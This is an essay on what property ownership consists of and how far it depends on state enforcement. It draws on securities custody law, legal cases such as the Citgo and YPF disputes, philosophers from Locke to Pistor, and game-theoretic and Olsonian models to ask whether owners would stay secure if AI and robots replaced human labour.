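# Property, State Enforcement and the End of the Need for Human Labour

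## What it means to own something

Property is a general term for the rules that determine who may use, control and transfer land, goods and other things of value. A property right is a claim to use a thing, exclude others from it, earn from it or transfer it, and other people have a duty to respect that claim. Owners seldom see such claims enforced, but courts, police and officials paid by the state back nearly all of them. States have so far needed the work, taxes and military service of the people whose property they protect. If AI and robots ended that need, whether owners kept their property would depend partly on what ownership consists of.

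### Possession and right

Possession is physical control of a thing, whether or not anyone recognises a right to it. A bicycle thief possesses the bicycle, though the victim still has the right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives a larger example. Jennifer decides to close a steel factory she owns, and her employees occupy the building to keep it running. They now possess the factory, but Jennifer can call the police, who will evict them without her having to do the work or pay for it herself.

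Enforcement is whatever makes people respect a claim. It includes police and courts, private force, and the expected reaction of others, such as neighbours who would shun a thief. This definition is broad enough to leave open whether property came before the state, which philosophers dispute.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defined property as a "sole and despotic dominion" over external things (quoted in Waldron and Penner 2026, *Notes to Property and Ownership*). Many later theorists describe it instead as a bundle of rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with title to a tangible thing typically has the liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to let others in and a power to transfer the title. Some theorists object to the bundle view and hold that property is a relation between a person and a thing. Even on their view,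 exclusive possession consists largely of restrictions on everyone else.

A narrow concept of property covers only what people can touch or occupy, so it excludes financial wealth such as company shares and bank balances. A broader concept, which better suits a discussion of wealth, covers every right that can pass to someone else, including everything that creditors could claim in a bankruptcy. A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes the depositor, a bond is a promise of payments, and a share is a claim to votes and to whatever dividends a company declares. A house is a physical object, but its market value depends on an entry in a land register and on other people staying out. Apart from clothes, furniture and cars, most of what a modern household or fund owns is a set of recorded claims on other people's conduct.

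### One share, from the investor to the court officer

Suppose an investor in the United States buys one share of a listed company through a broker. The broker's records show her as the owner, but the company's register probably does not. The *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, explains that many investors hold shares in "street name", meaning that the company's books list an intermediary in their place. Often that intermediary is Cede & Co., the nominee of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the main central depository for American securities. The investor has a claim on her broker, which in turn has a claim on DTC.

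The broker credits her dividends, forwards voting papers and sells when she tells it to. The official comment on section 8-503 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the D.C. Council (1997) publishes with its statute, describes her holding as a package of rights against the broker and the property the broker holds, "not a claim to a specific identifiable thing". She can normally enforce these rights only against her own broker. If the broker wrongfully sells the shares and cannot cover the loss, she must prove collusion to pursue a buyer who paid for them.

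Customers can usually survive a broker's bankruptcy, because the law separates their shares from the broker's own assets. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 8-503*, shares that a broker needs to cover its customers' claims do not belong to the broker, and with some exceptions its creditors cannot take them. When shares are missing, customers divide what remains in proportion to their claims. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which brokers fund under a 1970 act of Congress, then covers shortfalls up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash. In an example from SIPC's *Investor FAQs*, the trustee finds 90% of customer property, so an investor with $1 million in shares gets $900,000 from the pool and the missing $100,000 from SIPC.

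SIPC has a good record of protecting customers when brokers fail. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 330 broker liquidations in 55 years, with about $143 billion distributed to customers. Only $909 million of that came from SIPC's own fund, and the rest from the failed firms' estates. Of roughly 770,400 claims in completed cases, 355 exceeded the limits of SIPC's protection. Results were worse in the unfinished Madoff fraud case, where customers with claims above $1.8 million have so far recovered close to 73%. All of these rescues took place inside a working state, whose courts appointed trustees and whose Treasury can lend SIPC money through the SEC, so they are little evidence of what would happen if the state itself stopped helping.

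DTC keeps the ledger that shows how many shares each broker and custodian bank holds. Its parent company, DTCC, says it safeguards about 90% of all US securities, and DTCC's *Annual Report 2025* values the assets in DTC's custody at more than $100 trillion. These holdings are mostly computer records, which DTCC can manage from either Brooklyn or Dallas, though some paper certificates remain in a vault. DTC can also restrict a security through what the SEC calls "chills" and "freezes". DTC's own legal status depends on government. According to DTCC's *DTC Q1 2026 Financial Statements* (2026), it is a trust company under New York banking law, and state and federal bodies supervise it.

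A Delaware case suggests what an investor would have left if this ledger failed. In *In re Dole Food Company, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2017), Vice Chancellor Laster had to divide a settlement among holders of 36,793,758 shares, but investors submitted valid-looking claims for 49,164,415. More than 32 million shares had changed hands in the last three days before the company went private. DTC's ledger then ran three days behind trades, so a buyer and an intermediary still on the books could both claim the same share. Short sellers had also borrowed about 2.9 million shares and sold them. Brokers may lend a customer's shares without her knowledge, so the customer and the buyer could both believe they owned the same share. To find the true owners, the administrator would have needed records from over 800 brokers and banks. Laster judged this functionally impossible and sent the money to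 the holders on the company's register, chiefly Cede & Co., to pass down the chain. If a depository lost its records, an investor would still have her broker's statement, but someone else might also have a statement showing the same share.

A company's register determines whom the company must pay, and a Delaware corporation need recognise only the holders listed there. An investor can put her own name on the register through direct registration. She then no longer relies on a broker or depository, but she depends just as much on the company, and on a court if the company refuses to pay. If the company goes bankrupt, shareholders are paid after its creditors and often get nothing. Crypto assets come closest to possession without a register of names. The SEC notes that whoever holds the private key can transfer them, and an investor who gives the key to an unregistered intermediary may lose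 legal ownership.

When someone in the chain refuses to meet an obligation, the investor can sue, and a judge can order payment. If the loser doesn't pay, an officer has to seize an account or sell an asset, and the officer needs the backing of someone who can order the use of force. This usually goes unnoticed because the loser pays without being forced to.

The long fight over Citgo, a Houston refiner, shows the last step. TRT World's *Venezuela denounces US-authorised 'forced sale' of Citgo parent company* reports that the Canadian company Crystallex has sought compensation since Venezuela expropriated a mine in 2011, and that Venezuela did not pay a $1.2 billion arbitration award. Venezuela's state oil company owned shares in Citgo's American parent, PDV Holding, and a federal court in Delaware had jurisdiction over those shares. In November 2025 the judge approved a $5.9 billion bid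 on the recommendation of a special master, the officer who runs the sale. Creditors claim about $19 billion in total.

A year later the shares had still not changed hands. The sale needs a licence from the US Treasury's sanctions office, and BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen* cites a source who said the State Department was a main obstacle while the Treasury favoured the sale. Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) reports that the removal of Venezuela's president by American forces in January 2026 delayed the appeal. On 30 November a rival bidder, Gold Reserve, asked the court to cancel the sale and start again, according to The Rio Times' *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (2026). Few judgments involve foreign policy in this way, but a creditor whose government withholds consent has only the judgment left, and can wait,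 sell the judgment at a discount or try another country's courts.

### Expropriation and the price of a claim

Expropriation here means taking property from its owner without full compensation, though lawyers also use the word for takings that are fully compensated. It is outright when a government seizes the thing or cancels the claim, and partial when owners keep their title but taxes or rules leave it nearly worthless. Ordinary taxation does not count as expropriation, though the difference is one of degree.

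Argentina's seizure of the oil company YPF shows how much the value of a claim can depend on whether a court will enforce it. América TeVé's *Corte de apelaciones de EEUU suspende medidas para localizar activos de Argentina* reports that in 2012 the government took 51% of YPF from the Spanish company Repsol, which later received about $5 billion. The government made no offer for the remaining shares. Former minority shareholders argued in court that the company's bylaws required one, and in 2023 a New York judge awarded them $16.1 billion. An appeals court struck down the award on 27 March 2026 (AP, 2026). The judges held that Argentine law gave the shareholders no claim for damages, though they acknowledged, according to EFE's *Corte de Apelaciones de EEUU anula sentencia que obligaba a Argentina*, that Argentina had knowingly broken its promises to foreign investors. The Rio Times' *YPF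 Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026) reports that the trial judge closed the case on 19 October, leaving only a petition to the Supreme Court.

Shares in Burford Capital, the British firm that financed the lawsuit, fell by more than 40% immediately after the ruling, and YPF's rose 5%, according to MercoPress' *New York court overturns $16 billion ruling against Argentina in YPF expropriation* (2026). No oil field had changed hands, but it had become less likely that anyone would make Argentina pay.

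A short formula captures the effect. Let a claim pay *c* a year for ever, let *r* be the interest rate, and let *h* be the expropriation hazard, the yearly probability that the claim will stop being honoured. The payment due in year *t* arrives only if the claim has survived *t* years, which has probability (1−h)^t, and a buyer discounts it by (1+r)^t for the wait. The value is therefore the sum

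V = c(1−h)/(1+r) + c(1−h)²/(1+r)² + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1−h)/(1+r), so the series adds up to

**V = c(1−h)/(r+h).**

With c = 5 and r = 5%, a perfectly safe claim is worth 100. A hazard of 5% a year cuts that to 47.5, because the hazard acts much like an addition to the interest rate.

| Yearly hazard *h* | Value of the claim | Chance that it survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|
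| 0% | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 82.5 | 82% |
| 2% | 70 | 67% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 36% |
| 10% | 30 | 12% |

The formula assumes a constant hazard, no compensation after a taking, and a buyer who wants no extra reward for bearing risk. Inferring the hazard from a price is harder, because a certain tax of 52.5% on every payment would also bring the value down to 47.5. A low price alone therefore doesn't show whether buyers fear seizure or expect an ordinary tax. Distant dangers also have less effect on the price. A claim that is safe for 20 years and then becomes worthless still sells for about 62 today, which is a reason to be cautious about treating high share prices as proof that owners will be secure for generations.

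### Living from property

A rentier is someone who lives on income from property rather than work, such as a landlord or a retired person with a share portfolio. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If a country's income is 100 and workers receive 60, the capital share is 40%.

Labour-replacing AI means AI and robots that do nearly all economically and militarily useful work more cheaply than people. Most wages would then dwindle, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. People would have to live on income from what they owned or on what others gave them. Today, someone whose shares become worthless can usually still look for a job. In that economy she could not, so the hazard in the formula would apply to her whole livelihood.

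Does wealth depend on enforcement, or would people honour one another's claims without it? And does enforcement depend on the need for human labour? People now staff the brokers, courts and police forces that shareholders rely on, and taxes on people's earnings cover much of the cost of the courts and police. Rulers have protected property partly because they needed people to keep working and paying taxes. Once machines could do the work and the policing, whoever controlled the machines would decide which recorded claims to honour. That might be a government, a company or superintelligent systems, which are AI systems that far exceed people in practically every kind of thinking and planning.

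## Philosophical arguments about whether property comes before the state

The debate over whether property comes before the state involves three separate claims. The moral claim is that people can have a right to things before any law exists, so taking those things would wrong them even if there were no court. The legal claim is that law defines property, so without legal rules nobody could say what an owner owns. The causal claim is that holdings last only while someone enforces them.

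A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Crystallex, the mining company that sued Venezuela, had a legal right to payment once it won its award, and may well have had a moral right too, but it has not yet received the proceeds of the Citgo sale. Someone can also believe in natural rights and expect rulers to violate them. Only the causal claim is a prediction about what will happen to wealth, though judges, officials and voters can influence the result by acting on their moral and legal beliefs.

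### Labour and just transfer

John Locke made the best-known argument for the moral claim. In *Of Property*, a chapter he published in 1689, he assumed that God had given the earth to everyone in common. But nobody can eat an apple without first taking it from the common stock, and people would starve if they needed everyone's consent to take it. Locke's solution was that each person owns his body and therefore his labour. Someone who gathers acorns adds his labour to them, and since nobody else has a right to that labour, nobody else has a right to the acorns. Locke applied the same reasoning to land that a person tills and plants.

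Locke also set two limits on what people could acquire in this way. They had to leave "enough, and as good" for others, and they could keep only what they could use before it spoiled. He thought that early farmers met these conditions easily, because land was plentiful and farming made it more productive. If an enclosed acre yields ten times as much as a wild one, a farmer who lives off ten acres instead of a hundred leaves ninety for everyone else. Money loosened the spoilage limit. Gold doesn't rot, so once people agreed to value it, they could accumulate wealth without wasting anything.

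This argument fits acorns better than a share portfolio, and Locke didn't claim that labour settled every question of ownership. He wrote that communities settled property by law once they had built cities, and that in England nobody could enclose common land without the other commoners' consent. His *Second Treatise of Government* defines political power as a right to make laws for regulating and preserving property, and to use the community's force to carry them out. He thought people formed governments chiefly because their property was insecure without them. He could therefore accept much of the causal claim and still insist that a government wronged its subjects if it took their property without consent.

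Robert Nozick revived this position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his theory, a person has a just title to a thing if he acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or received it by sale or gift from someone with a just title. A separate principle covers how to correct past violations. Whether the resulting distribution is just doesn't depend on whether it is equal. In Nozick's example, everyone starts with a fair share of wealth, and a million fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and Nozick asked what complaint anyone could have, since the fans gave him money that was theirs to give.

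Nozick was less sure that labour could create ownership. He asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. He kept a version of Locke's "enough, and as good" condition, under which taking ownership of something must not leave others worse off than if they could still use it freely. Under this condition, if every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. Nozick expected free markets to satisfy the condition, but he wrote about economies in which most people could earn a wage. The condition would be harder to satisfy if a few people owned the land and machines that everyone needed, and nobody else had useful labour to sell.

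Nozick's theory also protects existing owners less than it seems to. An owner who relies on it needs a history of just acquisition and transfer, and few could show one. Title to much of the world's land goes back to conquest or fraud, which later sales don't remedy. Nozick conceded that past injustices might justify a more extensive state for a time.

### Property as a product of power, agreement or law

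Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that there is no "mine and thine" without a common power to keep people in awe. He argued that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what he wants, and anyone who plants or builds can expect others to join forces and take the results. This gives people reason to strike first and little reason to farm.

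Hobbes's sovereign ends this war, but the property he creates gives his subjects no protection against him. In a later chapter, *Of the Nutrition and Procreation of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes argued that a landowner may exclude other subjects but not the ruler, and he pointed out that the people of England had held all their land from William the Conqueror. He admitted that a ruler who acts from greed may break a trust and the law of nature, but held that subjects cannot accuse him of injustice because they have authorised everything he does. Locke thought it absurd to agree to such a ruler, and compared it to avoiding polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions. His reply concerns what people would sensibly consent to, and doesn't show that a ruler would be unable to take their land if he wanted it.

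David Hume agreed with Hobbes that nature assigns nothing to anyone, but he thought people could create property without a ruler. They do it through a convention, in which each person leaves others' goods alone because he expects them to do the same. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compared this to two men rowing a boat, who keep time with each other though neither has promised anything. The rule gains strength as people experience the trouble caused by breaking it. Hume thought that small societies could keep up such rules without a government, so on his account property depends on other people's conduct but not necessarily on a state.

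The convention is useful only when goods are scarce and easy to take, and when people care more for themselves and their families than for strangers. In *Of Justice*, Hume argued that if nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would bother with ownership, just as nobody claims to own the air. In a famine or after a shipwreck, people would seize what they needed to stay alive, and he doubted that anyone would call it a crime.

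Hume then imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist or to make humans feel their resentment. He thought humans ought to treat the creatures gently, but that the creatures would have no property, because they would hold things only for as long as humans allowed. People who lived among far more capable machines, or under a government that had no reason to fear or need them, would be in much the same position.

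Hume offered this as a thought experiment, and his real examples are less clear-cut. He wrote that European colonists had been tempted to imagine themselves this far above Native Americans, and had thrown off all restraints of justice. He also noted that men in many nations denied women any property, but that women could often win a share of rights through persuasion and charm, despite men's greater strength. A weaker group may keep some claims if the stronger one values its company or affection.

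Immanuel Kant took a position between Locke's and Hobbes's. In *Private right*, he distinguished physical possession from rightful possession. Someone who snatches an apple from a man's hand interferes with the man's body, but someone who takes it after the man has put it down wrongs him only if the man already owned it. Ownership therefore places a duty on everyone else even when the owner is absent. Kant argued that one person's will could not impose such a duty on all the others, and that it required a common authority. Since people must be able to own external things, he concluded that anyone may compel those he quarrels with to join him under a civil constitution. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2011) adds that they have an equal right to compel him.

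For Kant, a person's possession is provisional until a civil order makes it conclusive. Scholars disagree about how much a provisional claim is worth, because Kant sometimes called it "merely" provisional and sometimes treated it as genuine acquisition. In *The Science of Right*, he also held that a right and the authority to compel are the same thing. A creditor with a right to payment may use external force to obtain it, not only appeal to the debtor's conscience. This is a claim about what force would be justified, so a creditor may have full authority to compel a debtor in Kant's sense and still find that no court will help him.

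Jeremy Bentham went furthest in making property depend on law. A hunter who hides his prey in a cave can expect to keep it only until someone stronger finds the cave, while a farmer protected by law can expect to keep next year's harvest. Bentham thought property consisted of this settled expectation. Mises Wire's *Property Rights and the Will to Own*, which criticises his followers, quotes his conclusion: "take away the laws, all property ceases." In *Principles of the Civil Code*, Bentham added that the law cannot give one person a right without placing a burden on another.

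Bentham nevertheless told legislators to leave existing holdings alone. Cultivators owned their land in America, were tenants in England and were slaves in Russia, and he recommended preserving the distribution of property in all three countries. He argued that if a government took from some to make others equal, it would have to do so again the next day, and nobody would work for what he might lose. He divided the harm from attacks on property into four kinds: going without wealth, the pain of losing it, the fear of losing it, and the discouragement of industry.

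If AI replaced human labour, seizing property could no longer discourage much human work, although it might still discourage investment. Owners would suffer from loss and fear as much as before, but that would deter only a ruler who cared about their suffering. Much of Bentham's case for protecting property would then depend on the ruler's benevolence.

### Bargains, taxes and legal code

Twentieth-century writers applied the legal claim to ordinary markets. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the American legal scholar Robert Hale (1923) disputed the economist Thomas Nixon Carver's view that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale replied that the law also forbids people to use an owner's things without consent, even peacefully. A man without property may not eat the food that exists, because it all belongs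 to someone. He may not grow his own, because the land has owners too, and he can't make goods to sell without someone else's equipment. To avoid starving, he has to work on terms that some owner will accept.

Hale called this coercion but insisted that the word implied no blame. By his definition, even buying a bag of peanuts for five cents involved coercion, since the buyer pays to escape a legal duty to leave the peanuts alone. The libertarian writer bleedingheartlibertarian notes in *Are Markets Coercive?* that progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives now both use Hale's argument against capitalism. Because his concept of coercion covers both buying peanuts and bargaining under threat of starvation, it cannot by itself distinguish fair bargains from unfair ones. But his argument does show that law helps set the terms of bargains that people usually think of as private.

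Workers also have power over owners, because they can refuse to work. Hale observed that the law neither creates nor destroys this power, whereas customers can withhold their money only because the law protects it. If workers could not refuse to work, he wrote, a self-interested employer would give them only enough to keep them efficient, as he feeds his horses. If machines replaced workers, people would lose the bargaining power that Hale thought independent of the law. They could still withhold money and other property, but only while the state protected that property.

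In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied similar reasoning to taxes. They argued that nobody can be entitled to all of their pre-tax salary, because it comes from a market that needs a government, and the government needs taxes. This contradicts the common view that people own their pre-tax salary and the government takes part of it away. In Murphy and Nagel's view, if a woman earns $100,000 and pays $30,000 in tax, her property is the remaining $70,000, provided that the whole system of property and tax is just.

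A defender of natural rights can answer that dependence doesn't transfer ownership. Passengers depend on a ship's crew to keep their luggage from sinking, but the crew doesn't own the luggage. Murphy and Nagel wanted people to judge the system as a whole by standards such as fairness and welfare, instead of starting from income before tax. They didn't claim that a state may take whatever it likes. On their view, whether a new tax is a wrongful taking depends on whether the resulting system is just, so an owner can't settle the matter by pointing to what she had before.

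In *The Code of Capital* (2019), the legal scholar Katharina Pistor argued that lawyers turn ordinary assets into capital by adding legal code, by which she meant rules from property, contract, trust, company and bankruptcy law. The code can give an owner priority over other claimants, as a mortgage does for a lender. It can make wealth durable by placing it in a company that the owner's personal creditors cannot easily break up. It can also make a claim hold against everyone and let the holder convert it into state money. Private lawyers do most of this work, often under English or New York law, but they rely on courts to recognise the result. Owners can therefore depend less on any single government by choosing another country's law, but they still need governments.

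Pistor also discussed the Maya of southern Belize, who had long used their land under their own customs. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Belize held that these customs gave them constitutionally protected property, but the government was slow to mark out the land and protect it. The villagers had a plausible moral claim before the judgment and a legal one after it, but they still lacked secure control of the land.

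Owners did not always rely so heavily on a separate state. Claassen writes in *Property and Political Power* that French lords before the Revolution held courts as part of their landed property, while other people bought and sold public offices. The National Assembly declared this system abolished in August 1789. Claassen also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who argues that the richest people in modern democracies no longer defend their property themselves but rely on an impersonal bureaucracy. Their claims are far easier to trade than a lordship, but they have no courts or soldiers of their own.

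### Lawful seizures that seem unjust

Natural-rights theorists can accept all of this and still say that seizure is wrong. Law defines murder in detail and police protect people from it, but few people think murder would become acceptable if that protection ended. The comparison works less well for shares than for a farmer's field, because shares cannot exist without company law. But a share is partly a set of promises, and most people think it is wrong to break a promise even if no court would enforce it.

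Conventionalists, who hold that property comes from law or convention, find it harder to explain what is wrong with seizures that obey the law. In 1938 Nazi decrees forced Jewish owners in Germany out of their businesses, and most people would call this theft even though officials followed the law. Bentham could object that the decrees destroyed expectations people had built their lives on, and Hume could say that any observer with normal sympathy would share the victims' distress. Murphy and Nagel could condemn the legal system for singling people out by ancestry. These answers explain why the seizures were wrong without appealing to natural property rights.

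Slavery is a harder case for Bentham, who advised preserving existing holdings even in countries where the cultivator was a slave. When the British Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, it set aside £20 million to compensate slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The compensation respected expectations that the law had created. Locke's premise that each person owns himself implies that the slave owners never had the right they were paid for. A conventionalist can reach the same verdict only by judging the law against some standard outside it, which concedes part of the moral claim.

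### From moral rights to a forecast

The causal claim matters most for predicting whether owners will keep their wealth, and the older philosophers disagreed about it less than about the moral claim. Locke, Hobbes, Kant and Bentham all thought that holdings were insecure without a government. Hume thought a convention could protect them in a small society, but only while people gained from respecting one another's goods.

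A moral right to property may survive after the owner has lost the wealth that came with it. Czechoslovakia's communist government seized houses and businesses after 1948, and a 1991 law returned some of them to their former owners or their heirs. On Locke's view, these families may have had a right to their houses all along. If so, the right brought them no rent for about four decades, and it became valuable again only because a new government decided to honour it.

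Beliefs about rights can still help protect owners. Officials and soldiers who regard a seizure as theft may refuse to carry it out, and voters may punish the politicians who ordered it. In *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, Hume explained why such beliefs can outlast the interests that produced them. People sympathise with distant victims of injustice, teach their children to be honest, and don't want a reputation for stealing. But these attitudes protect owners only if the people who control enforcement share them. If machines did the policing, evicting an owner would no longer depend on the willingness of individual officers. If whoever controlled the machines also gained nothing from people's work and had nothing to fear from their resistance, owners would have to rely on the controllers' sympathy and habits, without the mutual advantage that Hume thought first led people to respect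 property.

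## Models of when the powerful protect property

Hume's argument about creatures too weak to resist depends on what a stronger party would gain by taking their goods and what it would risk. Biologists, economists and political scientists have studied this choice with formal models, whose assumptions are precise enough that the outcome can be calculated. A model can help identify which assumption makes the strong hold back, and whether that assumption would still be true if nobody needed human labour, though it can't prove what a real ruler will do.

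### Two parties and no state

Suppose that one party holds something and an intruder could try to take it. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *C* the cost of fighting and losing, and *p* the intruder's chance of winning. The intruder gains *V* with probability p and loses *C* with probability 1−p, so on average an attack pays when

**pV > (1−p)C.**

If the property is worth V = 10 and the loser of a fight suffers a loss of C = 20, an intruder with an even chance of winning (p = 0.5) can expect 5 − 10 = −5 from attacking and does better to leave the holder alone. An intruder with p = 0.9 can expect 9 − 2 = 7 and attacks. Attacking has a positive expected payoff when the intruder's chance of winning is above C/(V+C), which here is two-thirds.

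The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used this kind of calculation to explain how animals settle disputes. In their hawk–dove game, a Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove displays and retreats if the other animal attacks. Two Hawks have equal chances, so each gets (V−C)/2 on average. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove, and two Doves get V/2 each. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, defined a further strategy called Bourgeois, which is to play Hawk when owner and Dove when intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, the average payoffs with V = 10 and C = 20 are:

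| Strategy | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Bourgeois | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

In a population where everyone plays Bourgeois, each animal gets 5, and a newcomer who plays Hawk or Dove gets only 2.5. The rule therefore persists without police, promises or a sense of justice. This is close to the convention Hume described.

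The game shows that some convention can take the place of fighting, but it doesn't explain why that convention should favour owners. The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is just as stable with these numbers. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) point out in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* that such behaviour is rare in nature, and conclude that the classical model leaves out important biological details.

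It also assumes that owner and intruder are equally strong. Maynard Smith and Parker also examined unequal contests, and found that a convention favouring the weaker side is stable only if C/V is greater than p/(1−p), where *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning. This is the attack condition rearranged. At p = 0.9, the harm from losing must be more than nine times the value of the prize, and at p = 0.99 more than ninety-nine times. If the stronger side is certain to win, as it would be against Hume's weak creatures, no penalty for losing will deter it.

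A convention can also fail because the weaker side has too little to lose. *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (Grafen, 1987) considers animals that can breed only if they hold a territory, where territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. An animal without a territory that respects ownership will probably never breed, so it has almost nothing to lose by dying in a fight. Grafen called this the desperado effect. An intruder with a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 10 will attack if losing would reduce its payoff by less than about 1.1.

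A wage gives people without property something to lose. If the economy no longer needed their labour and they had no other income, some could become desperate enough to attack property owners. They would still need a chance of winning, so machines that made owners almost impossible to defeat would deter most of them. But whoever controlled those machines could then take the owners' goods at little risk.

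Grafen also warned that peaceful possession need not mean that intruders respect ownership. Intruders often retreat after testing an owner's strength, and when serious fights do occur, the owner may win because stronger animals hold the territories. Similarly, people may leave a rich man's house alone because they respect his rights or because they expect the police to come, and a long period without burglaries is consistent with either explanation.

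The payoffs in these games do not depend directly on labour, because the prize is fixed and worth the same to whoever holds it. But the value of a farm or factory to a conqueror depends on whether someone keeps it running.

### Bandits who settle down

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), by the economist Mancur Olson, bases a theory of government on the self-interest of bandits. "Roving bandits" take whatever they find and move on. People who expect such visits have little reason to produce anything, so the bandits soon find little to steal. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep rivals out does better by taking a regular share, because people who can keep the rest will go on working and saving. He also gains from preventing murder and paying for public goods, such as order, whenever they raise his tax receipts by more than they cost. Olson got the idea from reading about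 Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed other bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

This "stationary bandit" is as selfish as a roving one. He raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. Suppose that a country's income at tax rate *t* is 100(1−*t*)^*e*, where *e* measures how much people cut back when they keep less of what they produce. Revenue is then 100*t*(1−*t*)^*e*, and the ruler collects the most when *t* = 1/(1+*e*). If *e* = 2, he takes a third of income. If *e* = 0.1, he takes 91%, and if people don't cut back at all, he takes everything.

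When a ruler takes more of what people produce, they work less and also save and invest less. If robots replaced workers, only the loss of investment would still restrain the ruler. Olson observed that owners often move capital from dictatorships to stable democracies, even when it earns lower returns there, and owners of machines could also stop replacing them. But a ruler who could build and replace the machines himself would lose less if private owners refused to invest.

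Olson called the ruler's stake an "encompassing interest". A ruler who collects a third of any increase in national income benefits from a new road or a safer countryside, and will pay for such things until the last dollar he spends raises national income by three dollars. Olson compared him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than a wolf. The comparison depends on the cattle being worth more than their upkeep. Similarly, Olson argued that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

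A ruler could apply the same reasoning to workers whom machines had replaced, since they would produce nothing for him to tax. The machines' owners would be in a better position because they would still have income worth taxing. But the ruler would want to keep the machines running, and he would need another reason to leave them in private hands.

Democracies have a more encompassing interest than autocracies, because voters also earn market incomes. In Olson's example, a ruler takes a third of national income, and the last dollar he collects reduces that income by three dollars. He therefore loses one dollar of other revenue and breaks even. A majority that also earned a third of all market income would lose a further dollar of its own earnings, so it would stop at a lower tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a self-interested majority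 with market incomes takes less for itself than an autocrat does. If the majority earns a large enough share of market income, it takes nothing for itself.

The majority's restraint thus depends on labour even more than the autocrat's does. Most voters' market income today comes mainly from wages. If wages vanished and most people owned little, the majority would have almost no market income to lose, and the tax rate on owners that benefited it most would approach the autocrat's. Voters who held substantial shares in companies would keep some of their reason for restraint. In this model, owners would be safer if many people owned capital than if a few did.

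Olson's results also assume that rulers want revenue and pursue it sensibly. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that he treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson recognised that dictators spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but they still need revenue to do so. His theory has more difficulty explaining rulers who will make their countries poorer to destroy a class of owners or remake society.

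### Promises that a ruler has reason to keep

A ruler has less reason to care about next year's taxes if he may lose power before then. Olson concluded that a ruler with a short horizon will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would bring him while he rules, and that he will also stop paying his debts and print money. Roving bandits are the extreme case, since they have no interest in a place's future output.

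Even a secure ruler faces a problem of timing. He wants an investor to build a factory, so he promises to keep taxes low. Once the factory exists, the investor can't easily move it, and the ruler may do better by breaking his promise. The investor can foresee this and may decide not to build, which leaves both worse off.

A credible commitment, which is a promise that its maker will still find it in their interest to keep, or be forced to keep, when the time comes, solves the problem. Olson argued that an autocrat can never make a fully credible promise to respect property, because nobody in his country can overrule him. A ruler may therefore gain by accepting limits on his power, as English monarchs had to after 1688.

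Giving up power raises a commitment problem of its own. A dictator whose policies impoverish his country could in principle give up power in return for a generous pension, and everyone could gain. But he would have to trust the new government to keep paying him. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, attributes the survival of inefficient institutions to commitment problems. Rulers sometimes choose such institutions because they make it easier to extract wealth from the population.

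### Taxing an asset or seizing it

AI could make seizing property more profitable for a ruler than protecting and taxing it. Suppose an asset yields 100 a year under its owner, the ruler takes 30 of this in tax, and the interest rate is 5%. The tax is worth 30/0.05 = 600 to the ruler. If he seized the asset and his officials ran it badly, it might yield 20 a year, worth 400, so he is better off protecting the owner. If AI could run the asset as well as the owner, seizing it would bring him 100 a year, worth 2,000.

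| Ruler's choice | Yearly income for the ruler | Value at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the owner | 30 | 600 |
| Seize the asset and run it badly | 20 | 400 |
| Seize the asset and let AI run it well | 100 | 2,000 |

The ruler's reputation might still protect the owner. Other taxpayers who see the seizure may invest less or move their wealth abroad, which would reduce the ruler's revenue. Seizure brings him an extra 1,400, equivalent to 70 a year for ever, so he refrains only if he would lose more than 70 a year in taxes from them. If the loss lasted only ten years, it would have to exceed about 181 a year.

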